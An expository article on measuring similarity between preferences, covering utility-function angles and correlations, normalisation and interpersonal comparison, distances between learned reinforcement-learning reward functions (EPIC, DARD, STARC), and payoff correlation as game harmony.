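A ranking of lotteries reduces to a utility function if it meets four conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out. It must be complete and transitive. It must be *continuous*, which for lotteries means that if Ann prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse. It must also satisfy *independence*, which means that if Ann prefers L to M, she prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N, whatever N is and however biased the coin.

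### From lotteries to directions

Independence implies that Ann's opinion of a change in the probabilities doesn't depend on the lottery she starts with. If she welcomes moving ten percentage points of probability from c to b in one lottery, she welcomes it in every lottery that allows the move. We can write any such change as a list of five numbers that add up to zero. Ann welcomes it if

sum over all x of u(x) × (change in the probability of x)

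is positive. Adding the same amount to all her utilities doesn't affect this sum, because the changes add up to zero. Multiplying them by a positive number affects its size but not its sign. So we can take Ann's utilities (1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0), subtract their average and multiply by four to get 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, which represent the same preferences. If we picture the five numbers as an arrow in five-dimensional space, only the arrow's direction matters.

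*Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) describes the set of all such directions as a sphere. With three outcomes it is a circle, and with four it is the surface of an ordinary ball. The paper leaves out total indifference because it has no direction.

Each of the six strict orders of three outcomes takes up a 60-degree arc of the circle, so knowing a person's ranking narrows their direction only to that arc. Two people in the same arc rank the outcomes identically, but they disagree about some lotteries unless their directions are exactly the same.

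### Angles and correlations

The natural measure of overlap is now the angle between two people's arrows. It is 0 degrees if their preferences are identical and 180 degrees if they are opposite. The cosine of the angle is *Pearson's correlation*, the usual correlation coefficient in statistics:

ρ = sum of (u(x) − ū)(v(x) − v̄) / √(sum of (u(x) − ū)² × sum of (v(x) − v̄)²)

Here u and v are the two utility functions, ū and v̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all outcomes. Spearman's rho is the special case in which each person's utilities go down in equal steps.

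If we scale both arrows to length 1, the square of the straight-line distance between their tips is 1 + 1 − 2ρ. The distance is therefore

d = √(2 − 2ρ)

as Sourbut and colleagues point out. It runs from 0 for identical preferences to 2 for opposite ones. If some outcomes matter more than others, we can weight them in both formulas, but every outcome needs some weight. Otherwise two people could differ about an outcome with zero weight and still be at distance zero.

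If a change in the probabilities is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that two people disagree about whether it is an improvement is their angle divided by 180 degrees. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, propose a closely related measure for software that guesses a new user's preferences from those of similar users. Their measure is the probability that two people rank a pair of lotteries differently when each lottery is drawn at random, with all lotteries equally likely. This doesn't always match the angle exactly, because the set of lotteries has corners, which make some directions of change more likely than others.

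Durand and colleagues give an argument for the angle that resembles Kemeny and Snell's argument for counting pairs. They consider distances that we can measure along smooth paths on the sphere, and they impose two conditions:

- Renaming the outcomes makes no difference.
- If one person gradually comes round to another's preferences by the shortest path, the two keep agreeing about every pair of lotteries on which they agreed at the start.

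With four or more outcomes, the angle is the only distance that meets both conditions, up to a choice of unit. The second condition determines which paths are shortest, and a theorem by Beltrami then implies that the surface has the same curvature everywhere. The first condition rules out stretching the sphere in favour of some outcomes. With three outcomes, other distances also meet both conditions.

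### Two cases where order and correlation disagree

Suppose one person's utilities for three outcomes are (1, 0, 0) and another's are (1, 1, 0). Their correlation is exactly 0.5, and their directions are at opposite ends of a 60-degree arc. Changing the middle utilities to 0.01 and 0.99 breaks the ties, so both people now rank the outcomes identically, but the correlation only rises to 0.515. Like Ann and Dee, they choose differently between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two.

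In the other case, the two people's utilities for five outcomes are (100, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (100, 4, 3, 2, 1). They agree that the first outcome is best and disagree about all six pairs among the rest. But the correlation is 7,600/7,610, or about 0.999, because the first outcome is 78 above the average of 22 for both people, while their utilities for any other outcome differ by at most 3.

| | (1, 0.01, 0) and (1, 0.99, 0) | (100, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (100, 4, 3, 2, 1) |
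|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 1 | −0.2 |
| Correlation | 0.515 | 0.999 |
| Angle | 59° | 3° |
| Random pairs of lotteries reversed | about 33% | about 2% |

With more outcomes, the correlation between two people who rank them in the same order can be even lower. It can come as close as we like to 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of outcomes, but it can't be negative. Splitting one outcome into several can also lower the correlation. If the middle outcome in the first case is a holiday and we list it as nine holidays that differ only in the room number, the correlation between (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The angle therefore depends on the list of outcomes at least as much as tau does.

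The high correlation in the second case is reassuring only if the first outcome could actually occur. If it is never available, the utilities that matter are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1), and their correlation is −1.

When the extreme outcome can happen, though, correlation picks up a difference that the earlier measures miss. Suppose again that Ann's utilities for a to e are 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0, so that e is a disaster. Bob's utilities are the same but with the first two swapped, and Cal's are Ann's with the last two swapped. Counting reversed pairs puts Bob and Cal equally close to Ann, and the top-difference measure puts Cal closer. But Bob's correlation with Ann is above 0.999, while Cal's is −0.21, because Cal thinks the disaster is nearly as good as b and c.

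### Choosing a scale

Scaling every arrow to length 1 is one of many *normalisations*, rules that pick one utility function from all those that represent the same preferences. In one example, Ha and Haddawy set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, which turns the utilities (0, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 4) into (0, 1/2, 1) and (0, 2/3, 1). The straight-line distance between them is 1/6. Ha and Haddawy call such distances "rather ad-hoc", because another normalisation would give another distance and they know of no rule for choosing between normalisations. They make the same complaint about Spearman's footrule, which treats places in the ranking as utilities, although any other decreasing numbers would represent the ranking equally well.

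The choice is easier to understand if we start from a *norm*, which is a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that three familiar norms lead to three familiar normalisations if we scale everyone's utilities to be equally far from total indifference:

- If length is the largest number in the list, ignoring signs, everyone gets the same range from worst to best.
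- If length is the ordinary straight-line length, everyone gets the same variance.
- If length is the sum of the numbers, ignoring signs, everyone gets the same average deviation from the median.

These measures can disagree about who is closer to whom. Suppose Ann's utilities are again 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0. Ida's are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 0, so she differs from Ann by 0.5 on one outcome. Jon's are 1, 0.35, 0.1, 0.65, 0, so he differs from Ann by 0.4 on three outcomes. The table gives each distance, measured with the norm that matches the normalisation and divided by its maximum.

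| Everyone gets the same | Ida's distance from Ann | Jon's distance from Ann | Closer to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.50 | 0.40 | Jon |
| Variance | 0.29 | 0.42 | Ida |
| Deviation from the median | 0.47 | 0.44 | Jon |

The first row depends only on the largest disagreement, so it does not reflect that Jon has three of them. In the last row, Ida loses her lead because her high value for d raises her median from 0.5 to 0.75. This changes her standardised utilities even for outcomes that she and Ann value equally.

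### Telling true opposites from near-opposites

Sourbut and colleagues allow any normalisation that subtracts some kind of average and divides by a norm, provided that the norm is *strictly convex* and is also used to measure distance. A norm is strictly convex if a bend in a route always makes it longer. The straight-line norm has this property. The largest-gap norm doesn't, because some routes with a bend are as short as the direct one.

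Normalising with a strictly convex norm meets the requirement that only opposite preferences should be at the greatest distance. After normalising, everyone is at distance 1 from total indifference, so by the triangle inequality no two people are more than 2 apart. Because the norm is strictly convex, they are exactly 2 apart only when total indifference lies on the straight line between them, which means that one person's utilities are the other's with the signs reversed.

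Sourbut and colleagues show that the range can give the same result for exact opposites as for people who partly agree. Suppose there are three outcomes, x, y and z, and one person's utilities are (−1, 0, 1). The true opposite is (1, 0, −1), and the largest gap between the two is 2. The largest gap between (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1) is also 2, because the gap at y is only 1 and doesn't affect the maximum. But people with these utilities aren't opposites, since both prefer y to a lottery with a 60% chance of x and a 40% chance of z. The true opposite would prefer the lottery. The correlation with the first person's utilities is −0.87 for (1, 1, −1) and −1 for the true opposite, so it distinguishes the two cases.

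Mixing norms is worse, because it can count someone who partly agrees as more opposed than someone who disagrees about everything. In Ha and Haddawy's example, normalising by range and then measuring straight-line distance puts the true opposite 2.83 away and (1, 1, −1) 3 away.

With infinitely many outcomes, there is also the question of whether nearby utility functions represent nearby preferences. Kerry Back's *Concepts of similarity for utility functions* (1986) defines a notion of nearness that also applies when two people choose from different sets of outcomes, and shows that it corresponds exactly to closed convergence of preferences. A second, coarser notion counts more sequences of utility functions as convergent. Under this notion, if people's preferences approach a limit and their best choices converge, the limiting choice is still a best one for the limiting preferences. Both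 notions define when preferences approach each other, but neither singles out a scale, so they can't be used to determine whether Ida or Jon is closer to Ann.

### Comparing strengths between people

Durand and colleagues warn against comparing utilities between people, even when everyone's are on a standard scale. In their example, two people's standardised utilities for the same candidate are −0.71 and −0.79. This doesn't mean that the second person dislikes the candidate more, because the scale gives everyone's preferences the same overall strength by definition.

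Lotteries can show how much a person cares about one pair of outcomes relative to another pair, but not how much they care relative to someone else. The two travellers, for example, agree about every lottery even though only one of them is thrilled by Cardiff.

We need to compare the strength of people's preferences whenever we add up their welfare. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a society's utility must be a weighted average of its members' utilities. Since each member's utilities have an arbitrary scale, the weights mean nothing until we fix the scales. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, describe Harsanyi's result as the basis of most applied welfare analysis, but criticise it because it may overlook how welfare is distributed.

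Suppose Kim's utilities for three outcomes are (1, 0, 0) and Lou's are (0, 1, 1). If we set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, every outcome has a total of 1, so the group should be indifferent. Amartya Sen pointed out that we could just as fairly set the worst outcome at 0 and the sum over all outcomes at 1. Lou's utilities then become (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the first outcome has the highest total, 1 compared with 1/2 for each of the others. The correlation between Kim's and Lou's utilities is −1 on either scale.

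Philosophers and economists disagree about whether any scale is the right one. Daniel Hausman argues that if utility is only a measure of preference strength, the zero-to-one rule is the only possible basis for comparison. In *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, Narens and Luce (1983) doubt that utilities are comparable at all. Yet we often seem able to tell that one person wants something more than another does, and anyone who wants to maximise total preference satisfaction has to rely on such judgements.

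*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours equal variance, arguing that it gives everyone an equal say. It objects to equal ranges mainly because they give too much influence to anyone who sorts outcomes into just two classes. Such a person's whole range is at stake in almost any choice between the classes. Someone who cares about a few extraordinary outcomes has only a small part of their range at stake in an ordinary choice, and so almost always loses. The paper makes this point with moral theories instead of people. If we give an absolute ban on lying the same range as a utilitarian theory whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony, telling one lie counts as much as causing all that agony.

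This is a good argument against equal ranges as a rule for sharing influence. It is weaker as an argument about how strong people's preferences are, because a fair vote can give two people equal influence even if one cares far more than the other. The paper distinguishes these two purposes without adopting either.

Measures of overlap mostly avoid the dispute. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a thousand doesn't change the angle between his utilities and Ann's, their correlation, or the share of lotteries the two rank differently. Such rescaling also doesn't change the correlation between two players' payoffs in a game. Ann's loss from letting Bob choose doesn't depend on his scale either, because we measure it in her units.

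Total or average welfare requires comparing strength of preference between agents, and so do the measures for delegation games that use it. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar et al., 2026) also relies on such comparisons to study how badly an election can go if ballots show only rankings. It can add up how poorly a candidate suits each voter only because its model measures this as a distance in the same space for every voter. With rankings alone, no voting rule without lotteries among the candidates can guarantee a total distance of less than three times the minimum. The paper gives a rule that can do better if voters must also mark their strong preferences.

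### Without independence or completeness

Suppose a parent has one treat and two children, doesn't mind which child gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either. This violates independence, which implies that the toss is as good as giving the treat to either child. If the first child is certain to get the treat, the parent prefers to shift some probability to the second, but only until the chances are even. The arrow representing the parent's preferences therefore points towards the second child for some lotteries and towards the first for others, so it doesn't make a single angle with anyone else's arrow.

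*Spherical Preferences* (Chambers and Echenique, 2019) weakens the independence condition for preferences over lists of at least three numbers. It requires only that the ranking of two changes stays the same when we add a third change at right angles to both. The paper proves that if complete, transitive and continuous preferences meet this condition, either the direction of improvement is the same everywhere, as in expected utility theory, or there is a central point that is best or worst and only the distance from it matters. In the second case, two people with different ideal points can agree about nearly every small change in one region and disagree about nearly every one in another. We can still calculate the share of pairs they rank differently, but this is an average over regions and may not describe any of them well.

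Dropping completeness replaces the single arrow with a set of arrows, one for each utility function that fits the person's judgements. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, use data from 44 students who each answered 42 questions about their preferences over lengths of life. In a typical question, students said how many further years in good health, if guaranteed, would be as good as a coin toss between two other numbers of years. An answer of p years to a toss between m and n gives the equation u(m) + u(n) = 2u(p), and many utility functions can satisfy all of a student's equations. To compare two students, Ha and colleagues average the share of reversed pairs over all the functions that fit each student's answers.

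This average puts any incomplete ranking at a positive distance from itself. Suppose we know only that two people both prefer a to b and b to c. Each person's preferences could then point in any direction within the same 60-degree arc. If every direction in the arc is equally likely, the average angle between the two is 20 degrees, although our information about them is identical. Ha and colleagues think this is desirable, because two people who give the same answers may still have different preferences. As before, that is right only if the gaps exist because nobody asked about those comparisons, not because the outcomes are incomparable.

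## Distances between reward functions

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine receives a score after each action, and training makes it better at earning a high total. The rule that sets the scores is a *reward function*. For most real tasks nobody can write down a rule that captures what people want, so engineers often learn one from data, such as people's choices between two attempts at the task. They then need to know how far the learned function is from the true one.

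At each step the machine is in some state s, takes an action a and reaches a next state s′ with a probability that depends on the environment. The reward function gives each transition a number, R(s, a, s′). A reward that comes t steps later counts γ^t times as much, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. Every reward function therefore ranks policies by J.

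Ranking policies by reward is close to ranking lotteries. An outcome is now a complete history of states and actions, its utility is the discounted total of its rewards, and each policy produces a lottery over histories. However, the ranking covers only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

Suppose a robot starts in the house and at each step either stays where it is or goes through the gate between the house and the garden. Let γ be 1/2. The table gives four reward functions and the straight-line distance of each from the first.

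| Reward function | Stay home | Go out | Stay out | Go home | Distance from garden pay | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden pay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | the same |
| Tenfold garden pay | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 12.7 | the same |
| Lump sum | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2.4 | the same |
| Home pay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | opposite |

Home pay is the closest of the three to garden pay, although it is the only one that ranks policies differently. If we divide garden pay and home pay by a hundred, they are only 0.02 apart but still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that, in general, rescaling can put two equivalent reward functions as far apart as we like, and two opposite ones as close together as we like.

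The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward function and score it with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why this can mislead too. The policy may score badly because of the training rather than the learned reward function. Even a good score may not last, because a machine that shares only the user's first choice may do badly once that choice becomes unreachable.

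### Changes that don't affect the ranking of policies

Lump-sum pay is equivalent to garden pay because of *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition from s to s′. Over a whole history these additions cancel, apart from −Φ for the starting state, which no policy can change. Lump-sum pay is garden pay with a potential of 0 at home and 2 in the garden. The robot gets the full value of a permanent stay when it enters, and has to pay it back if it leaves.

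The refund is essential. Under "entry pay", which gives 1 for going out and nothing for anything else, the robot does best by going out and in forever. Under garden pay, that behaviour is worth only 4/3, while going out and staying out is worth 2.

The other harmless change is *redistribution over next states*, which alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average. Suppose a robot has time either to plant a seed, which sprouts half the time, or to sweep the path, which earns 0.75. Whether planting earns 2 for a sprout and 0 for a failure, or 1 in either case, its average reward is 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

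Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. Two such functions can still rank outcomes differently. Of the two ways to reward planting, one ranks a sprout above a failure and the other ranks them equally. This doesn't affect what the robot should do, because the robot can't control whether it gets a sprout or a failure.

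### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first distance that compares reward functions directly and ignores shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state, each drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of s, every reward for leaving s falls by the same amount, and so does their average. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. If all draws are equally likely, garden pay and lump-sum pay both become −1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2.

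EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is half the correlation distance for utility functions.

In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, two reward functions for a robot on a small grid with a cliff have the same best policy if the robot always moves as intended. If it sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them takes a detour away from the edge. Watching a robot that never slips would not reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

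Another test of EPIC used reward functions learned for a maze. Two were within 0.07 of the true function, and policies trained on them scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true function. Two others were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and policies trained on them scored −27 and −31. The distances also predicted which functions would produce good policies in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

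The measured distance depends on which transitions we sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward function except that it gives a larger reward near a false goal behind a wall. Mirage was only 0.017 from the true function with transitions from a robot moving at random, and even closer with transitions from an expert, but a policy trained on Mirage scored −30. A mixture of random and expert moves reached the false goal often enough to raise the distance to 0.40.

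Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) found in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC needs rewards for impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, because it draws states independently. Learned reward functions have no training data on these transitions, so the rewards they assign to them are arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could actually follow.

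In a task that involved avoiding bouncing balls, a policy trained on one learned reward function did at least as well as one trained on the true function. The distance between the two functions was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. With a simulated robot arm, policies trained on two learned functions scored 82 and 33. Under EPIC, the worse function was slightly closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182). Under DARD, the better function was closer, at 0.050 against 0.064, but this gap is small given the large difference in performance. Wulfe and colleagues add that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very short steps towards a goal.

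Skalse and colleagues object that neither method removes redistribution. In one of their examples, only one action in one state earns any reward. The first function gives 1 if the machine then stays in that state and a tiny amount if it moves to another, and the second swaps the two amounts. In any environment, both functions reward a policy in proportion to how often it takes that action in that state, with earlier times counting for more. They therefore always rank policies the same way, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

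The opposite error, a small distance between reward functions that favor very different behavior, is more dangerous. Suppose two functions give tiny, opposite rewards for everything the robot can do and large, identical rewards for teleporting, which it can't do. The teleporting rewards dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance between the functions can be arbitrarily small even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

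Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits *regret*, which is how much we lose, as measured by one reward function, if we follow the best policy for the other. But their limit is proportional to the overall size of the rewards, including those for teleporting, so a loss can be tiny on that scale and still be everything the robot could have gained. Wulfe and colleagues proved no limit on regret for DARD.

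### The STARC construction

Skalse and colleagues' answer is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each member of the family works in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function R with a standard version c(R), so that two functions get the same version exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide c(R) by its length, to remove differences of scale. (If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it alone.)
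3. Measure the distance between the results.

The first step must be linear, the second can use any norm, and the third can use any metric within constant factors of a norm. Every distance built this way is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

A convenient choice for the first step is *value-adjusted levelling*. Pick any policy π, and let V(s) be the total reward we can expect by following π from state s. Then

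c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The advantage of action a under policy π is how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Averaging over the next states that can actually follow removes the effect of redistributing reward among them, and using the value function V as a potential removes the effect of reward shaping.

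Suppose that under π the robot always stays where it is. Garden pay and lump-sum pay both become 0, 2, 0, −2, and home pay becomes 0, −2, 0, 2. After each reward function is rescaled to length 1, the straight-line distance from garden pay is 0 for lump-sum pay, 0.77 for entry pay, and 2, the maximum, for home pay. If the robot instead goes through the gate at every step under π, the distances for lump-sum pay and home pay are still 0 and 2, but the distance for entry pay rises to 1.17.

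### Soundness and completeness

Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected total reward under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. For example, R₁ could be the true function and R₂ the learned one. Let range₁ be the difference in J₁ between the best policy and the worst.

A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all R₁ and R₂,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂)

whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). Suppose training replaces policy π₁ with π₂, which does at least as well by the learned function. Soundness limits how much this can cost by the true function, as a share of everything at stake. The limit holds wherever training starts and stops, while Gleave and colleagues' result covers only the best policies.

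A distance is *complete* if there is a constant L above zero such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂)

This means that when the distance is large, some change of policy that does not reduce reward under the learned function greatly reduces it under the true one. The definition also requires the distance between two functions to be zero if each gives all policies the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

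In this example, garden pay is the true function and entry pay is the learned one. Entering and staying earns 2 under garden pay and 1 under entry pay. A robot that leaves home with probability 2/3 at each step and always comes straight back also earns 1 under entry pay, but only 1 under garden pay. Replacing the first policy with the second therefore loses half of garden pay's range, which is 0 to 2. No other replacement that earns at least as much under entry pay loses more.

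Let W, for worst-case loss, be this largest share. If d is sound and complete, W is at least L × d and at most U × d. If another distance d′ is also sound and complete, with constants L′ and U′, then L × d ≤ W ≤ U′ × d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′. By the same argument, d′ is at most U/L′ times d. Any two sound and complete distances therefore agree up to constant factors.

We can describe a policy by listing how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. J is then the sum of these numbers weighted by the rewards, so each reward function has a direction in the space of policies. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of the angle between the directions of the two reward functions. This extends the angle between utility functions to cases where only some lotteries are available.

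Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions, which holds if we care only about which distances approach zero together. But constant factors can matter a great deal when we read a single distance. Entry pay is 0.77 from garden pay on one version of the distance and 1.17 on another, though the worst loss is one half in both cases. The constants also depend on the environment, and the theorems show only that they exist, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean that at most 10% is at stake.

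### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they found the best policy for each function and calculated how much it loses under the other function, as a share of that function's range. They averaged the two losses to get the regret, then calculated how well each distance correlates with it.

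| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, nothing removed | 0.304 |
| The same after rescaling only | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with straight-line length and distance | 0.856 |
| STARC with sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

The STARC distance in the fifth row is the fair one to compare with EPIC and DARD, because all three use straight-line length and distance. Based on the squared correlations, EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and this STARC distance for about 73%.

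The choice of norm matters too. The 36 STARC distances in the test all have the same guarantees, but their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. EPIC's standard version had a correlation of 0.830 with one norm and 0.052 with another. Rescaling is also essential. Value-adjusted levelling without it had a correlation of 0.146, lower than with neither levelling nor rescaling.

A distance outside the STARC family scored best, at 0.876. It removes shaping but not redistribution, and weights transitions by how likely they are. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has much the same effect as removing redistribution, since it ignores impossible transitions. The test covers only the losses of best policies, so it doesn't check the stronger guarantee about every pair of policies.

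They also tried a STARC distance on Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose positions and movements vary continuously. Here they had to estimate the distance from samples, using a neural network for V.

| Compared with the true reward function | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same function with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A function with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random function | 1.38 |
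| The exact opposite | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think that errors in the estimate add up because the calculation makes them all positive, which could explain why the first estimate is too high but not why the last is too low. Independent errors in the two reward functions would explain both, since they pull the correlation towards zero and the distance towards 1.41. Estimates like these can rank several candidates, but they can't show that a learned function is equivalent to the true one.

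### Limits and later work

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. We can still calculate the distances in continuous environments, as with Reacher, but without the guarantees.

STARC distances also depend on the environment. Suppose the robot plants its seed in poor soil, where only a quarter of seeds sprout. Under one reward function, a sprout earns 2 and a failure earns nothing, so planting is now worth 0.5 on average and the robot should sweep for 0.75 instead. Under the other, planting earns 1 whether or not the seed sprouts, so the robot should still plant. The distance between the two reward functions goes from 0 in good soil to the maximum in poor soil. Someone who tests a learned reward function in one environment and uses it in another has to measure the distance for the second.

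A distance that ignores the environment cannot be complete in every environment. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment in which actions have no effect on what happens next, so every policy does equally well and regret is always zero. In that environment, a complete distance would have to be zero between any two reward functions.

The theory also covers only one agent. If several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so the distance between two reward functions could change as the other agents change their behaviour. Skalse and colleagues leave this case to future work.

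A more practical difficulty is missing data. EPIC and DARD work badly when the data contain few of the possible combinations of states. On a grid of 100 squares there are at least 10,000 transitions from one square to another, but a robot that can move only to neighbouring squares makes fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC, unlike EPIC and DARD, needs V. Estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison should avoid.

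Their own distance, SRRD, takes more of its averages from transitions that are in the data. They tested it by having a program identify which agent had produced some behaviour, using reward functions inferred from the behaviour or specified by hand. The tests covered 28 combinations of task and type of reward function, including tasks with video games, robots and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 combinations and than DARD in 24. The gains were often small, and on the hospital records its best accuracy was 63%, compared with 61% for EPIC. Like EPIC, SRRD removes shaping but not redistribution, so it can give a nonzero distance between functions that rank all policies the same way.

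All these distances need a true reward function for comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them particularly when the data include true rewards, which is normal in a benchmark but not when the rewards represent what a person wants. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in for the true function. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true function, which someone still has to establish, then by the triangle inequality a learned function that is 0.1 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true one.

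Another approach is to infer the person's reward function from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far this can go wrong, partly using STARC distances. Any such method has to assume a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and they consider the real relationship too complex for any simple model to capture fully. Even with the right model, several reward functions may fit the same behaviour. If we see the robot enter the garden and stay there, its reward function may be garden pay, or one that gives 1 for entering and takes away 3 for leaving. We can't learn which one it has by watching it follow its best policy, even though the two functions are 0.46 apart if we calculate V for a robot that always stays where it is.

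## Agreement between players in a game

Distances between reward functions are defined for settings where only one agent acts. When two agents act, what each gets also depends on what the other does. Game theorists describe this with a *payoff table*, in which each row is an action for one player, each column is an action for the other, and each cell is an outcome with a utility, or payoff, for each player.

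In a *common-payoff game*, the two players receive equal payoffs in every outcome, as when two drivers meet on a road and both gain by keeping to the same side. In a *constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, as when two people divide a fixed sum of money. Most games are neither. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), there are 726 different games with two players and two actions each, even counting only how each player ranks the outcomes.

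In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner asked how to assign a number to the games between these two extremes, and what information we would need beyond the payoff table. Turner had been working on this with Jacob Stavrianos, and they proposed several criteria:

- Common-payoff games should get the highest score and constant-sum games the lowest.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, should make no difference.
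- The score should probably depend on how the players act as well as on their payoffs.
- One player may be more aligned with the other than the other is with them.

The second criterion affects how we read the first. Tripling one player's payoffs in a common-payoff game makes the payoffs unequal, but the score has to stay at the maximum. If neither player's actions affect anyone's payoff, the game is at both extremes, so we have to treat it as an exception, like total indifference.

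### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game between the extremes is the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. But both players would get more from mutual cooperation.

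Ann most prefers to be the only one who defects, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and Bob alone defecting. Bob's ranking is the same with the first and last outcomes swapped. Ann and Bob disagree on the order of five of the six pairs of outcomes, so tau is −2/3. The correlation between their payoffs is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on only one of the six pairs of outcomes, as both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they disagreed about this pair too, they would have no reason to promise each other to cooperate. Kendall's tau gives this pair no more weight than any of the other five.

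### Correlation between payoffs

One reply to Turner was to use the correlation between the players' payoffs, which the economist Daniel Zizzo had already proposed under the name *game harmony*. *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) shows that the correlation is 1 in common-payoff games and −1 in constant-sum games. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs, so it meets Turner's first two criteria.

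Harmony also helps predict how often people cooperate. Zizzo reports that its correlation with average cooperation was above 0.8 in an experiment with well-known games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and above 0.55 in one with randomly generated games. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* finds that simple harmony measures explain at least two thirds of the variation in average cooperation across a set of well-known games.

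If mutual cooperation paid 4 each instead of 3, the correlation would rise from −0.69 to −0.47, so harmony predicts more cooperation. Equilibrium theory misses this because the players' rankings and the equilibrium would stay the same. *Game harmony* (Zizzo and Tan, 2011) therefore presents harmony as a behavioural approach that doesn't rely on equilibrium. One of Zizzo's explanations is that people treat a harmonious game like the coordination games they already know. Another is that they start to think as a team.

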